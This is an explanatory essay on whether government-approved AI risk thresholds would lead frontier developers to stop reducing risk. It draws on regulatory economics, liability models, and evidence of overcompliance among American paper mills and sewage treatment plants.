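# Whether government-approved AI risk levels stop developers from reducing risk further

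## What does it mean for a government to approve a level of AI risk?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers and governments fear that these models could help terrorists obtain biological weapons or help criminals attack critical infrastructure, and some fear that a future model could escape human control. Nobody can train and release these models at zero risk, so a developer that releases one accepts some risk for everyone. A government approves a level of risk when it declares a certain probability of a certain harm acceptable. For example, it could announce that no model may have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths.

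Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have used approved risk levels for decades, and some researchers want governments to do the same for AI. One worry is that developers would stop working on safety once they reached the approved level. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, and there is evidence on how firms have responded to long-standing government limits on pollution, workplace exposure to chemicals, product hazards and industrial accidents.

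### Risk thresholds and their stand-ins

In this field, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A *risk threshold* is a limit stated in those terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Its real-world example comes from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

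A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires extra safeguards. For instance, a developer might require stronger protections against misuse before releasing a model that can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A *compute threshold* is cruder because it is based only on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into the class that may pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

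Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, but both proxies are imperfect. A model may have a dangerous capability and still do little harm, because few people want to misuse it or because society's defences are good. A threshold based on capability alone leaves out these factors. But people can measure the proxies, whereas estimates of the risk itself are still unreliable.

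Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are both types of *risk acceptance criteria*, which are stated conditions under which a risk counts as acceptable. These criteria don't have to include a number. For example, regulators may accept a risk because the operator uses the best available technology, or because the people exposed to it have consented. A government states how much harm it is prepared to accept only when it sets a risk threshold. It could require capability thresholds from every developer without ever specifying a probability.

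Even a numerical threshold needs a baseline. Where a danger existed before AI, as cyberattacks did, Koessler and colleagues would usually have the threshold limit the increase in risk that a model causes. They want that increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if each developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest, every release may add only a little risk while the total climbs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this "boiling frog" problem as unsolved. A government that approved a series of small increases could approve a large total increase without meaning to.

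### Two lines with a duty in between

Many industries use two risk thresholds rather than one. In British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between these thresholds, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That typically means reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The scheme dates back to the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

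The middle band makes a large practical difference. With a single limit of 1 in 10,000, the operator of a plant at 1 in 20,000 could stop there. Under the British scheme the plant may run, but the operator must keep making improvements until the risk falls to 1 in a million or the remaining measures cost far more than they are worth. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe how the UK's nuclear regulator checks this. Operators submit a safety case, a written argument that sets out the hazards and explains why further reductions would be disproportionately expensive, and the regulator judges each plant individually. It relies less on numbers than regulators do in the United States, where operators must show a risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or in France, where the figure is 1 in 100,000. Critics call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive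 caution and stifled innovation.

If firms stop reducing risk once they reach an approved level, the harm to society depends partly on how regulators chose that level. Koessler and colleagues reviewed several industries and concluded that most regulators appear to have copied numbers already in use elsewhere, while few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. The Dutch nuclear regulator is particularly averse to large accidents and caps the yearly probability of one with 10 × N deaths at 10⁻⁵/N². An accident that kills 10 people may therefore have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 100 people at most 1 in 10 million. With this much variety, a copied number is unlikely to be exactly the point where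 further safety stops being worth its cost.

### Who decides now

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that their products meet it. In AI, companies have so far defined acceptable risk themselves. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would also define thresholds, in time for the next summit in Paris (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

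The Paris meeting seems to have produced mostly discussion. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post on an expert session there, the talks "started this urgent process" but left open what should happen when a developer crosses a threshold. Some participants pointed out that it is hard to set probability thresholds like aviation's for a technology with few recorded accidents and a very wide range of uses. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds.

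Companies, meanwhile, wrote capability thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues found in February 2026 that these were still the usual way to decide whether a risk was acceptable. It can be hard to tell how much risk a company accepts by adopting one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on risk tolerance because the developer promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without stating what that level was.

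Legislation in the EU and California increasingly requires developers to have frameworks like these, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says existing regulations contain few substantive standards. A company generally needs some safety policy, and how detailed it must be depends on the jurisdiction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) argues for a common minimum standard across companies, which suggests that governments had not already set one. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists what is emerging across the major capitals: a shared list of the gravest risks, a threshold based on compute, testing before deployment, and incident reporting. None of these is a probability, and as of December 2026 no government appears to have approved a numerical probability of AI catastrophe. The dispute over how approval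 would affect developers is therefore about an untried policy.

### Why some researchers want a government figure

The main argument for having regulators choose the acceptable level of risk is that most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it (economists call this an externality). Koessler and colleagues infer that regulators have both more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to make this choice. They also expect a limit fixed in advance to curb motivated reasoning, because a company with a model ready to ship has a strong incentive to find whatever risk estimate it receives acceptable.

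They also argue that if the same unit, such as expected deaths, applied to both cyber and biological risks, developers could spend their safety budgets consistently across the two. And a regulator that set only a risk level would not need to prescribe safety measures that might soon be obsolete. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions similar proposals, in which governments set a risk level for certain domains and private institutions find efficient ways to stay below it.

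Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds, but they recommend a more cautious use of them for now. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and they would not let an estimate alone decide whether a company may release a model.

Other specialists also distrust companies, but not all of them want to leave the choice to the state. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest score, −1.43, while the equivalent statement about governments scored −0.42. Respondents generally wanted several parties to set thresholds together. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues,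 2025) takes a similar position, and would involve government, academia and civil society. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call for democratic deliberation over how much harm to human life is acceptable.

### The worry about stopping

An approved level is often called a ceiling, which causes some confusion. It is the maximum risk allowed, so it sets a minimum standard of safety that developers are free to exceed. The fear is that in practice they will do no more than the level requires.

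In the textbook procedure for managing risk, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation estimates a risk and compares it with its criterion for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and estimates again. Once the risk is acceptable, the product can go ahead, and the procedure doesn't require further reduction unless the criterion itself includes something like ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable").

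The claim that approved risk levels stop developers from reducing risk further can mean two things. Suppose a government approves a yearly catastrophe probability of 1 in 10,000. Without this limit, developer A would have accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000. It now cuts its risk to the approved level and goes no further, although reaching 1 in 50,000 would have cost little considering the lives at stake. This is *stopping at the limit*, and it still makes A ten times safer than before. Developer B would have reached 1 in 50,000 without a limit because it feared lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Once the government declares 1 in 10,000 acceptable, B lets its risk rise to that level. Here the limit has backfired, because B's risk is five times what it would have been without one.

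Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. If regulators find firms bunched just under a legal limit, that fits B's behaviour as well as A's. To tell which it is, they need to know what the same firms would have done with no limit, which is much harder to find out. A's conduct is a reason to set a stricter level or to add a duty that continues below it, but only B's is a reason to doubt whether the government should approve a level at all.

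Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections to risk thresholds: AI risks are extremely hard to estimate; a general-purpose technology has more consequences than its maker can foresee or answer for; companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates; and choosing a level requires hard moral trade-offs, such as deciding what a life is worth. Neither version of the worry that developers will stop at the approved level is among them. If anything, they suggest that thresholds could give companies a continuing incentive to innovate in safety, which may make it cheaper and more effective. They may well be right, but a company that finds a cheaper way to reach the threshold can keep the savings instead of using them to reduce risk further.

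As a claim about an approved probability of AI catastrophe, the objection does not seem to have a published advocate. The nearest relative is a theoretical result about minimum safety standards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two firms. A general-purpose developer first brings a model to safety level β₀, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular market and may raise safety further, to β₁. In the simplest version revenue is rβ₁, so it grows with final safety, and the developer takes a share δ of it. The payoffs are:

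- developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are what each firm pays for its own contribution. An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, shows how a rule can reduce safety. Suppose r is 4, the firms split revenue equally, and both cost factors are 1. With no regulation, each firm adds one unit of safety, the final level is 2, and the developer earns 3. Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a final level of at least 1.6. The developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist must then supply the whole 1.6 and will still make a small profit. The developer's earnings rise to 3.2 and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. A floor of 2.2 would have raised safety, because the specialist could not lawfully sell anything less.

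So the damage comes from weak floors, which the same researchers define, in a plain-language account for Fast Company Middle East, as floors at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. B faces exactly this kind of floor, but safety falls in the model for a different reason. The developer in the model does less because the law requires someone else to do the remaining safety work, while an approved level of catastrophe risk would bind the frontier developer itself. Laufer and colleagues also plot a case with one developer and three specialists. A floor on the developer alone improves safety slightly in all three markets, and floors on both the developer and the specialists improve the least safe market further without backfiring. For rules aimed at frontier developers, their model is therefore mild evidence against the claim that an approved level makes things worse, and B would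 need some other reason to do less on safety.

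## Why would a firm stop at the approved level, and why might it go further?

If developer B lets its risk rise once the government has approved a level, the approval must have removed some reason it had to keep risk lower. In the usual economic account, firms spend money on safety because accidents cost them money. With or without a law, a firm keeps spending until the next dollar of safety would save it less than a dollar.

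Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into a short formula. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the accident does harm h, society's total bill is x + p(x)h. The firm's own bill is

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

The firm takes less care than would be best for society whenever the probability that victims sue (q) is below 1 or the harm (h) is larger than the firm's assets (y), since it can't pay out more than it has. Victims may never sue if the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, a larger harm costs the firm nothing more, so a company with $100 billion has no more reason to avoid a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $200 billion one.

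### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a limit changes this calculation. A developer's model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each $100 million of yearly safety spending halves that chance. The catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion. The developer owns $100 billion and would lose all of it if victims sued. There is an even chance that they would, so a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion on average.

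The first $100 million cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% and saves the developer an expected $250 million a year. Each further $100 million halves the risk again, so the second saves $125 million and the third only $62.5 million. If the developer can spend in small steps, it stops when an extra dollar reduces its expected losses by just one dollar. After x million dollars of spending, the risk is p = 0.01 × 2^(−x/100), and an extra dollar reduces expected losses by (ln 2/100) × p × L dollars, where L is the size of the loss in millions of dollars. That equals one dollar when p is about 144/L. The developer's loss would be $50 billion (L = 50,000), so it stops at a risk of 0.29%, after spending $179 million. Society's loss would be twenty times larger, so the best risk level for society is twenty times lower, about 0.014%, which costs $612 million to reach.

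Suppose a regulator sets a pass-or-fail limit of 0.1%. The developer has to spend $332 million to operate, and the regulator offers no reward for reducing risk further. Spending another $100 million would save society an expected $500 million a year but the developer only $25 million, so the developer stops at 0.1%.

A limit of 0.5% has no effect by itself, because the developer is already below it. In Shavell's model, a firm that faces both a standard and liability takes the level of care the regulator requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. But if meeting the 0.5% limit also frees the developer from all liability, a catastrophe no longer costs it anything. The developer then cuts its spending to $100 million, and its risk rises to 0.5%.

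| Rule | Developer's yearly spending | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $179 million | 0.29% | $3.1 billion |
| 0.1% limit | $332 million | 0.1% | $1.3 billion |
| 0.5% limit, liability remains | $179 million | 0.29% | $3.1 billion |
| 0.5% limit, compliance removes liability | $100 million | 0.5% | $5.1 billion |
| Society's best point | $612 million | 0.014% | $0.8 billion |

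The developer stops at the 0.1% limit, but the limit doesn't make things worse, since the risk is about a third of what it would be with no rule. The developer passes up an improvement worth $500 million that would cost $100 million, but the limit didn't cause that. With no limit, it was passing up an improvement worth $1.4 billion for the same price.

The limit increases risk only if it is laxer than the level the developer would have chosen and approval removes some of the developer's reason to choose a safer one. A lax limit that leaves liability unchanged has no effect on risk. Under the 0.1% limit, which is no laxer than the developer's own choice, even full immunity leaves the risk at 0.1%.

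These conditions may not be rare, though. A regulator seldom knows how far each firm would reduce risk on its own. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't observe how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard, suited to a firm that poses average danger. More dangerous firms ought to exceed that standard, and in the model, liability often makes them do so. These are the firms that would take less care if compliance removed their liability.

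### The compliance defence

A compliance defence wholly or partly protects a firm from liability if it met the official standard. American courts have traditionally offered only a weak version. They treat breaking a safety standard as negligence in itself, but compliance as just one piece of evidence that a firm took due care. Some reformers have wanted compliance with federal product standards to rule out liability, or at least to create a presumption in the firm's favour.

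Even a partial defence can weaken the incentive to reduce risk below the approved limit. If meeting the 0.5% limit cut the developer's $50 billion loss by $10 billion, it would choose a risk of 0.36%. If the reduction reached about $21 billion, it would stop at the 0.5% limit. Even without a change in liability law, a developer may lose less after a disaster if it can tell a jury or its customers that the government had declared its risk acceptable.

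In Shavell's analysis, a regulator that can count on liability should require less care than one that can't, because liability will push the more dangerous firms further and a lower standard spares the safer ones needless expense. This creates a further danger if a legislature later adds a compliance defence and nobody revisits the standard, which was set on the assumption that liability would supplement it. The danger is smaller where liability is so weak that no firm in the model exceeds the standard, because the regulator should then set the standard as though liability didn't exist. The worked example is close to this case. Liability leads the developer to stop reducing risk at 0.29%, so it doesn't help a regulator aiming for 0.014%, and giving up liability would not reduce safety.

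The defence also has benefits. Fear of lawsuits can discourage useful activity as well as careless activity, and immunity gives firms a strong reason to meet the standard if they can choose whether to do so. With no rule, the developer's spending and expected loss total $324 million a year. If the government offered it full immunity for reaching 0.11%, which costs $318 million, the developer would accept, and its risk would fall by more than half. Whether the defence helps or hurts depends on how much safety the government requires in exchange.

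### Who keeps the savings from better technology

Safety methods get cheaper over time, so a limit's long-run effect depends partly on what firms do with improvements. Jaffe et al., in a review of research on environmental policy and technological change, write that rules prescribing a particular technology give a business no financial reason to beat the target. They add that under a "best available technology" rule, a business that adopts a better method may face a stricter requirement as a result. A limit on the risk itself also gives firms no reward for reducing risk below the limit.

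Suppose the developer in the example learns to halve its risk for $50 million instead of $100 million. Under the 0.1% limit, it now complies for $166 million and saves the other $166 million. Its risk stays at 0.1%, because without the limit it would go no lower than 0.14% even at the new price. The best level for society, however, has fallen to 0.007%. If the developer instead paid a yearly charge equal to the whole expected harm, it would cut its risk to that level, and the invention would be worth $328 million to it. With no limit and no charge, the invention would be worth only $112 million. So the limit gives the developer more reason to innovate than no rule would, but only about half as much as a full charge would.

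A fixed limit also becomes less strict as safety gets cheaper. If the cost of halving the risk fell again, to $25 million, the developer would go to 0.07% on its own, and the 0.1% limit would no longer constrain it. A compliance defence that was harmless when the government approved the level would then become harmful.

In 1989, Milliman and Prince ranked pollution policies by how much an industry would save if all its firms adopted a cleaner technology. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005) reports that auctioned permits ranked first, followed by emission taxes and subsidies, with free permits and fixed standards last. Critics objected that an industry's total savings are not the same as a single firm's incentive to adopt the technology. As the technology spreads, the price of permits falls, and a firm gets the lower price whether or not it adopted, so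 auctioned permits give it no more incentive to adopt than free ones do.

The low ranking of fixed standards has held up better, but not in every market. Requate concludes that taxes and permits usually perform better than standards in competitive markets, but that the ranking is unclear when a few firms dominate. Jaffe et al. cite one model in which standards and taxes encourage more research than permits if firms compete on how much they produce, but less if they compete on price. Frontier AI has few firms, so the case that a fixed limit discourages innovation there is weaker than the ranking suggests.

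### Fear of a tighter limit

A firm may also hold back because it expects the regulator to respond to good results by demanding more. Once an invention lets the developer halve its risk for $50 million each time, meeting a limit of 0.01% costs $332 million, the same as meeting 0.1% did before. A regulator that learned of the invention could therefore tighten the limit tenfold without raising the developer's compliance costs. The developer's gain from the invention would then drop from $166 million to $45 million, the value to it of a lower risk of being sued. If compliance removed liability, the gain would be zero. A developer that foresaw this might not look for the invention, or might keep quiet about it.

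A firm may stop at the approved level because doing better could lead the regulator to tighten the standard, which economists call the ratchet effect. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled this as a game in which a regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to comply, the regulator revises the standard in response, and the firms then compete for customers. In the model, a monopolist invests 0.12 units in innovation if the regulator can commit to its original standard, and nothing if it can't. Without that commitment, the regulator ends up requiring the monopolist to remove only 77% of the harm from each unit of output, instead of 90%.

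With two competing firms, investment falls only from 0.10 to 0.08 and the standard from 98% to 97%. A firm that holds back risks its rival innovating, prompting a stricter standard and leaving it with higher costs. Puller gives real cases that look like this. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules. Unocal, an oil company, gave California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol without mentioning its pending patents. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later awarded Unocal 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them.

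A firm has an incentive to outdo its rival only if it can keep its advantage. When 40% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, investment in the two-firm model falls to 0.04, and when 80% leaks it falls to zero. Yet society would normally want firms to share safety techniques. Puller solved the model for particular numbers and warns that the results are sensitive to them, so the model is better evidence that competition can offset the ratchet than that it usually does. The firms in the model also never do more than the standard requires, so fear of the ratchet raises risk by weakening the standard they end up with.

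A firm can also influence the standard by moving early. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, studied a market with two sellers in which the higher-quality seller commits to a quality level before the government sets a minimum. The government then sets a weaker minimum than it otherwise would, and society ends up worse off. A company that visibly exceeds the current rules may therefore lead the government to adopt weaker rules later.

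### Safety margins

A firm's actual risk varies around its target, and measurements of that risk contain error. The argument so far leaves out both problems. A firm that aims exactly at the limit will fail about half the time, so it has to aim for a lower risk to be fairly sure of passing.

The margin a firm needs below the limit depends on how large the errors in risk estimates are. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three. A firm that wants a 95% chance of passing must aim 1.645 standard deviations below the limit. Since 3^1.645 is about 6.1, its true risk must be about one-sixth of the limit. For a 99% chance, it must be about one-thirteenth.

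In the worked example, a 0.1% limit would then lead the developer to reduce risk to about 0.016%, at a cost of $593 million. This is very close to the best level for society. The closeness is a coincidence of the numbers, but it shows that a margin for error can achieve as much as a far stricter limit. However, the size of the margin depends on the consequences of failing. A 95% chance of passing is the right choice here for a developer that would lose about $1.5 billion by failing. A developer that could adjust its model and retake the test next week would choose a smaller margin, and one that could manipulate the estimate might not need any.

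More accurate measurement also reduces the margin a firm needs. If the typical error fell from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, a firm could aim for about half the limit and keep the same 95% chance of passing, but its true risk would triple. A regulator that improved the test without lowering the limit could therefore increase risk.

Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, tested the basic idea on American water polluters, most of them sewage treatment plants. The study used the compliance ratio, which is a plant's actual discharge divided by its legal limit. Among 764 plants with no lasting change in performance over the period, those with more erratic discharges polluted considerably less on average, as the theory implies. The typical plant had less than a 1% chance of violating its limit in a given month, which seems very cautious. Horowitz suggests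 that one reason is that managers can't easily prove good work when results are this noisy, so a spotless record may be the safest way to look competent.

Horowitz also explains what would narrow the margins. Annual averages vary less than daily readings, so plants would pollute more under a limit on the annual average and less under a daily limit. Tradable permits could remove the margin altogether, because a plant could pollute at its limit on average, selling spare permits in good months and buying more in bad ones.

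### Other reasons to do better than the limit

Firms sometimes exceed one requirement as a by-product of meeting another. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, describe how paper mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, which remove both solids and the organic matter that uses up oxygen in rivers. A mill that runs this process hard enough to meet its limit on one pollutant may end up far below its limit on the other. Because of this joint reduction, a low compliance ratio for a pollutant doesn't necessarily mean that the mill was trying to reduce it.

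Customers may pay for better performance. Arora and Gangopadhyay (1995) showed in *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance* that if consumers value environmental quality, ordinary competition can lead firms to exceed the legal minimum. A minimum standard can also lead the best firms to improve. In Ronnen's (1991) model, from *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, a standard forces low-quality sellers to improve, which narrows the quality gap and intensifies price competition. The high-quality sellers, who already met the standard, then raise their own quality to set themselves apart.

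Other models of the same kind reach the opposite conclusion. Garella (2004) found that a standard set just below the quality of the worst product on the market, which every firm already meets, can still reduce the leading firm's investment in quality. *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (McCannon, 2018) models uncertain innovation and finds that a minimum standard raises the expected quality of the worse product but can lower that of the better one. These results support the claim that a standard can make a good firm do worse than it would with no rule, even if liability doesn't change. But all of these models, including Ronnen's, concern qualities that buyers pay for. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so it's doubtful how far either set of results applies to AI risk.

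Neighbours can put pressure on a firm even if they aren't its customers. Horowitz estimated that if discharges didn't vary at random, plants would still discharge only about 60% of their limits, and attributed the gap mainly to community pressure. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on margins, because the effects of community characteristics were large but imprecise. Small plants in poorer places tended to be more likely to violate their limits. Horowitz also asks whether managers cite the legal limit to convince neighbours that their plants are doing well. If they do, approving a laxer limit could weaken the pressure by giving managers an easier benchmark.

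Finally, a firm may go further now because it expects a stricter rule later. This looks like the reverse of the ratchet effect, and which of the two applies depends on what the firm thinks will trigger the stricter rule. If its own good results would trigger it, the firm has a reason to hold back. If the limit will tighten on a set date regardless, the firm may as well meet the future limit the next time it has to buy equipment. If the regulator will tighten the limit only when firms fail to improve, they have a reason to hurry. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues for using the threat deliberately, and that a government would sometimes do best to leave firms uncertain whether regulation is coming.

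But early investment doesn't seem to explain paper mills' low discharges. If mills had bought oversized equipment because they expected tighter limits, further cuts would now cost them almost nothing. Shimshack and Ward cite an earlier study that rejected this prediction.

### What each account predicts

If firms do only what the limit requires, their risk levels should cluster just below it. They should all reduce risk when the regulator tightens the limit, and cheaper technology should lead them to spend less rather than reduce risk further. If firms instead hold back because they fear that doing better will prompt the regulator to tighten the limit, they should also cluster just below it, but some could reduce risk further at little cost and are hiding this. Those firms should improve more when the regulator credibly promises to leave the limit alone for some years. If one firm holds a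 patent on the best method, we would expect it to lobby for a stricter limit.

If firms keep a safety margin to avoid exceeding the limit by accident, the gap between their results and the limit should be widest where results are most erratic. It should widen when regulators punish violations more severely and narrow when measurement improves. A firm that keeps such a margin may still care about safety only enough to pass the test, so a low compliance ratio doesn't refute the claim that firms work only to the limit. If firms reduce several risks jointly, their performance on one risk should change when the regulator changes the limit on another.

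The remaining motives should make performance vary with the kind of firm. If liability is the motive, rich firms whose harms are easy to trace should do better than poor or anonymous ones, and changing a limit that the rich firms already beat comfortably should not affect them. If the motive is pressure from customers or neighbours, the best performers should be companies with well-known brands or plants in prosperous areas. If firms expect a limit to tighten, they should improve before the new one takes effect, particularly when they are replacing equipment anyway.

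If an approved level increases risk, firms that were already safer than that level should become less safe after the government approves it, while similar firms elsewhere should not. If the compliance defence is the cause, the decline in safety should be largest where meeting the standard gives firms the most protection in court.

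## Do polluters stop at the permit limit?

American water pollution data offer a good test of these predictions. Each large factory or sewage works has a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it may release, and it must report its discharges every month. Researchers can therefore calculate its compliance ratio, which is its discharge divided by its limit. Most paper mills and sewage works have ratios below 0.5, meaning they discharge less than half of what the law allows. If plants stopped at the limit, their ratios would bunch just below 1.

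The evidence from air pollution is more favourable to the objection. The federal government limits pollution in each county's outdoor air, and researchers have found that efforts to reduce it focus on the places and days that determine whether a county passes.

### Paper mills

Shimshack and Ward followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004, with a gap in 1997. They looked at two pollutants, suspended solids and organic waste. On average, the mills released 38% of the organic waste and 31% of the solids that their permits allowed. In a typical month, only about 1% of mills broke a limit.

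The mills reported these figures themselves, but employees who falsify reports can go to prison. Shimshack and Ward also checked whether mills reported different discharges when inspectors were present, and found no sign that they did.

Low ratios could mean that the limits were so lax that beating them cost nothing. McClelland and Horowitz (1999), in *The Costs of Water Pollution Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, tested this on data from 1992, when mills released half of the organic waste their permits allowed. They estimated that removing one more ton cost about $13,000, so the mills were paying substantial sums to cut pollution further than the law required. A mill at 40% of a very lax limit may still pollute too much, though, and to find out, a regulator would have to compare the $13,000 with the harm a ton does.

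Shimshack and Ward mainly studied how mills respond when a regulator gets tougher. For each mill, they compared discharges in the year after the state fined another mill with discharges at other times. They allowed for the season, nationwide changes from year to year and each mill's own long-term trend. If mills aimed only to stay under the limit and could control their discharges exactly, a fine on another mill would change discharges only at the few mills that were breaking the law.

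The average mill cut its releases of organic waste and solids each by 2.4% of its legal limit. That was about 6% of the organic waste it had been releasing and 8% of the solids. Just 39 fines over the whole period, with a median of $9,000, had this effect. Mills apparently took them as a sign that the state was serious about enforcement. Shimshack and Ward's earlier paper, *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), found that a single fine reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year.

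They also checked how the response differed between cleaner and dirtier results. In the table, the 25th percentile is a fairly clean monthly result and the 90th is a fairly dirty one. The reductions are in percentage points of the legal limit.

| Monthly result | Organic waste, % of limit | Reduction after a fine | Solids, % of limit | Reduction after a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 17 | 2.6 | 13 | 2.2 |
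| Median | 33 | 2.3 | 25 | 3.5 |
| 75th percentile | 55 | 3.9 | 43 | 5.3 |
| 90th percentile | 75 | 4.1 | 62 | 5.7 |

Every row is below the legal limit and still improved, though the dirtier results improved more. Simpler tests also supported the finding. Among mills other than the one fined, organic waste was 5% lower in the year after a fine than in the year before, and solids were 10% lower. When Shimshack and Ward shuffled the fines at random among mills, the effect disappeared.

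This is strong evidence that a limit backed by penalties can lead polluters to cut discharges even when they are already well below the limit. But this effect explains only a little of the mills' overcompliance. The average mill was more than 60 percentage points below its limits, and a fine lowered its discharges by 2.4 points. Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain why discharges were so low to begin with.

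### Why a mill at 40% of its limit worries about fines

Discharges vary a lot, so a mill that usually stays well below its limit can still exceed it. The microorganisms that clean the wastewater are sensitive to temperature, acidity and the mix of waste they receive, and many of the treatment basins are outdoors. About half of all violations for organic waste came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit.

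To test whether this randomness explained the response to fines, Shimshack and Ward estimated how much each mill could reduce its expected fine by cutting its discharges slightly. If the fine is the same for every violation, a slight cut helps only in months when the mill would otherwise have ended up just over the limit, so the benefit depends on how often its discharges fall near the limit. If the fine rises with the size of the violation, a slight cut lowers the fine in every month with a violation, so the benefit depends on how often the mill violates. They ran the test under both assumptions. They also estimated separately how each mill's discharges varied from month to month, because some mills had occasional very bad months while others varied evenly around their average.

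After a fine elsewhere in the state, the mills that stood to gain most from cutting organic waste cut it more. A mill's risk of breaking its organic waste limit also predicted how much it reduced solids, but its risk of breaking its solids limit did not. The same treatment removes both pollutants, and violations for organic waste were about twice as common as those for solids. The mills' reductions in solids therefore seem to have been at least partly a by-product of efforts to avoid fines for organic waste.

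Randomness and joint reduction together were enough to explain the mills' response to fines. Shimshack and Ward conclude that the degree of overcompliance changes with enforcement because of ordinary financial incentives rather than altruism. The mills could therefore have responded to fines this way even if they were working only to pass.

### Sewage works and their neighbours

Horowitz studied sewage works and other plants using data from 1992 to 1999. Their permits usually limited organic waste to a monthly average of 30 milligrams per litre, but they often discharged only about 6, a compliance ratio of 0.2.

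Whether randomness alone could justify so much caution depends on how much a plant's discharges vary. Suppose a plant's monthly discharges follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and it discharges a fifth of the limit in a typical month. It would have a 1% chance of violating the limit in any month if one standard deviation were a doubling, which means it would more than double its typical discharge about one month in six. A steadier plant with the same typical discharge would have much less than a 1% chance of a violation.

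Horowitz estimates that plants whose discharges didn't vary would discharge about 60% of the limit, or 18 milligrams per litre when the limit is 30. For a plant that actually discharges 6, the safety margin would then account for the 12 milligrams between 18 and 6, and something else for the 12 between 30 and 18. This split is rough, because every real plant's discharges vary and the 60% figure is an extrapolation.

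Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, reached the same conclusion from monthly data for 1991 to 1999. Plants with more variable discharges had lower median discharges, but even after accounting for this, the researchers found that plants discharged less than their permits allowed. The two studies share a researcher and cover nearly the same years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

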